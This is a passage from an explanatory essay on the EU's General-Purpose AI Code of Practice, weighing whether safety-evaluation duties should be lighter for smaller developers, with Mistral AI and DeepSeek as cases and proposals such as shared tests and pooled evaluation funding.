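Civil society groups criticised the Code as too lenient. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that contributed to the drafting, objects to both exceptions to outside testing. It argues that models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them, how and where. It also complains that the final stages of drafting included several closed-door workshops with developers, and that the Code largely formalises the existing policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

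CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead described the chapter as a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices". If CSET is right, even the leading developers will have to spend considerably more to comply, whereas on ALLAI's view compliance should cost them little because they already do much of the work.

Both views may be partly correct. A company can have a policy on testing for dangerous abilities without running tests that meet Appendix 3. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft with passages from leading companies' public documents. The passages show what the companies say they do, which is not enough to establish how well they do it.

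ALLAI's point implies a disadvantage for smaller developers. Rules modelled on the practices of three large companies will suit those companies best, while a newcomer has to create the framework, the reporting process and the evaluation team from scratch.

### Should the standard depend on the size of the company?

The main argument for asking less of small firms is that evaluation has large fixed costs. The $1.5 million programme above would cost 3% of annual turnover for a company that turns over $50 million, but 0.015% for one that turns over $10 billion. If safety rules drive small developers out, a few large companies will face less competition, and fewer independent groups will be able to find faults in their methods.

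Outside evaluators are scarce too. If only three groups can test for biological risks and the largest developers book them months ahead, a small company may have to delay its release even if it can pay for the tests. It could lose customers over a delay of a few months, particularly if its main advantage is releasing models quickly.

A model that helps someone attack a hospital network does the same damage whether its developer has 40 employees or 4,000. A lower standard of evidence for smaller firms would mean that the AI Office knew less about some models for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are.

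Small companies can also have weaker incentives to avoid a disaster. If an attack causes €1 billion of damage, a company with a turnover of €50 million can't pay for it. Fines give smaller companies a stronger incentive, since the maximum for that company is €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, compared with 3% for a very large one. But a fine comes after the harm, and a company that has already gone bankrupt won't pay it.

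Company size can also be the wrong measure of resources. A developer with 100 staff and €1 billion from investors can afford good tests, while a firm with 600 staff may be close to bankruptcy. California largely avoids burdening small companies by applying its main duties only above $500 million in revenue, but that limit can miss a well-funded developer that sells very little.

### Two real cases

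Mistral AI, a French developer that signed the Code, is small compared with OpenAI. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The money raised puts its balance sheet far above the €129 million limit, so it would count as an SMC only if it had fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of no more than €150 million. The invented $1.5 million programme would cost less than 0.1% of what Mistral raised.

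For Mistral, then, the financial barrier-to-entry argument is weak. A shortage of experts could be a bigger problem, because investors' money can't increase the number of virologists with experience of testing AI models by next spring. The AI Office could help Mistral find evaluators without accepting weaker evidence from it.

DeepSeek is a harder case. In its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, the company estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. A $1.5 million evaluation programme would have added 27% to that. This percentage overstates the burden, because the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, but the cost would still have been noticeable.

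DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, coding and reasoning, and it let anyone download the model. A lower standard for firms that spend less would therefore have covered a model that was unusually capable for its cost and that DeepSeek could not recall.

V3 might have fallen below the compute threshold anyway. It used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk based on its abilities. ALLAI warned about the same gap, citing the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that someone adapts to produce manipulative content on a large scale.

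The cost argument for a lower standard is stronger for DeepSeek than for Mistral, but so is the safety argument against one. If a company can build a highly capable model for a few million dollars, evaluation will take a larger share of its budget, and more companies will be able to build models that need evaluating.

### Making good evidence cheaper

Shared tests would lower costs without lowering the standard. If a new cyber range cost $1 million to build and five developers split that equally, each would pay $200,000 plus the cost of its own runs. Companies can also share documents. METR (2025) released a safety framework based on the Code into the public domain, with sections on evaluation teams, rigorous evaluations and similarly safe models. A start-up can adapt it instead of paying lawyers to write one.

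A developer that copies a framework has only promised to follow it, though. Even with a shared test, each developer still has to find the prompts and tools that get the best performance from its model, and test its own safeguards by attacking them.

Pooled funding could cover some of that work. If the developers under the Code had a combined turnover of €200 billion and paid 0.01% of it into an evaluation fund each year, the fund would raise €20 million annually. That would pay for more than ten programmes like the one above, and a company with a turnover of €50 million would contribute only €5,000. Large developers would object to subsidising their rivals. Their objection would be fair for ordinary business costs, but the tests protect the public, so taxpayers could reasonably contribute as well. The fund should spend part of the money on training evaluators, since otherwise it may only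 raise the fees of the few there are now.

Scaling duties to risk is arguably the fairest option, because it reduces the work where there is less danger. The Code already does this in places. For example, it exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one downloadable model, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The chairs of the second draft thought they might need more detailed tiers if many more companies came under the rules. In their statement on the final text, the chairs of the safety chapter also asked for a quick, reliable way for a provider to contest the presumption that its model carries systemic risk.

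Deciding that a model is low-risk still requires evidence, and a developer that picks its own screening test will be tempted to pick an easy one. The AI Office could run a standard set of secret tests on models near the threshold. A small company whose model was clearly behind the frontier would then avoid the full assessment, but a powerful model would still need it, even if the model was cheap.

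Longer deadlines help only with some tasks. The Code does not limit how long a company may test before release, so a small developer can already take 16 weeks instead of four. Extra time for paperwork would do little harm if the AI Office received the main results first, but the interim Model Report need not contain them. Allowing small companies a delay of 30 business days instead of 15 would therefore leave the office without the results for twice as long. Letting a company release first and test later would be worse, particularly if the model could be downloaded.

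A small company can also choose a claim it can afford to support. Instead of paying for a large uplift study to show that its model gives novices little help, it could assume that the help is substantial, keep the model on its own servers and spend the money on testing its filters and monitoring. This doesn't work if the company publishes the model's parameters, because users can then remove the safeguards. The company would have to show that the model itself was safe enough to release, which may require the expensive study.
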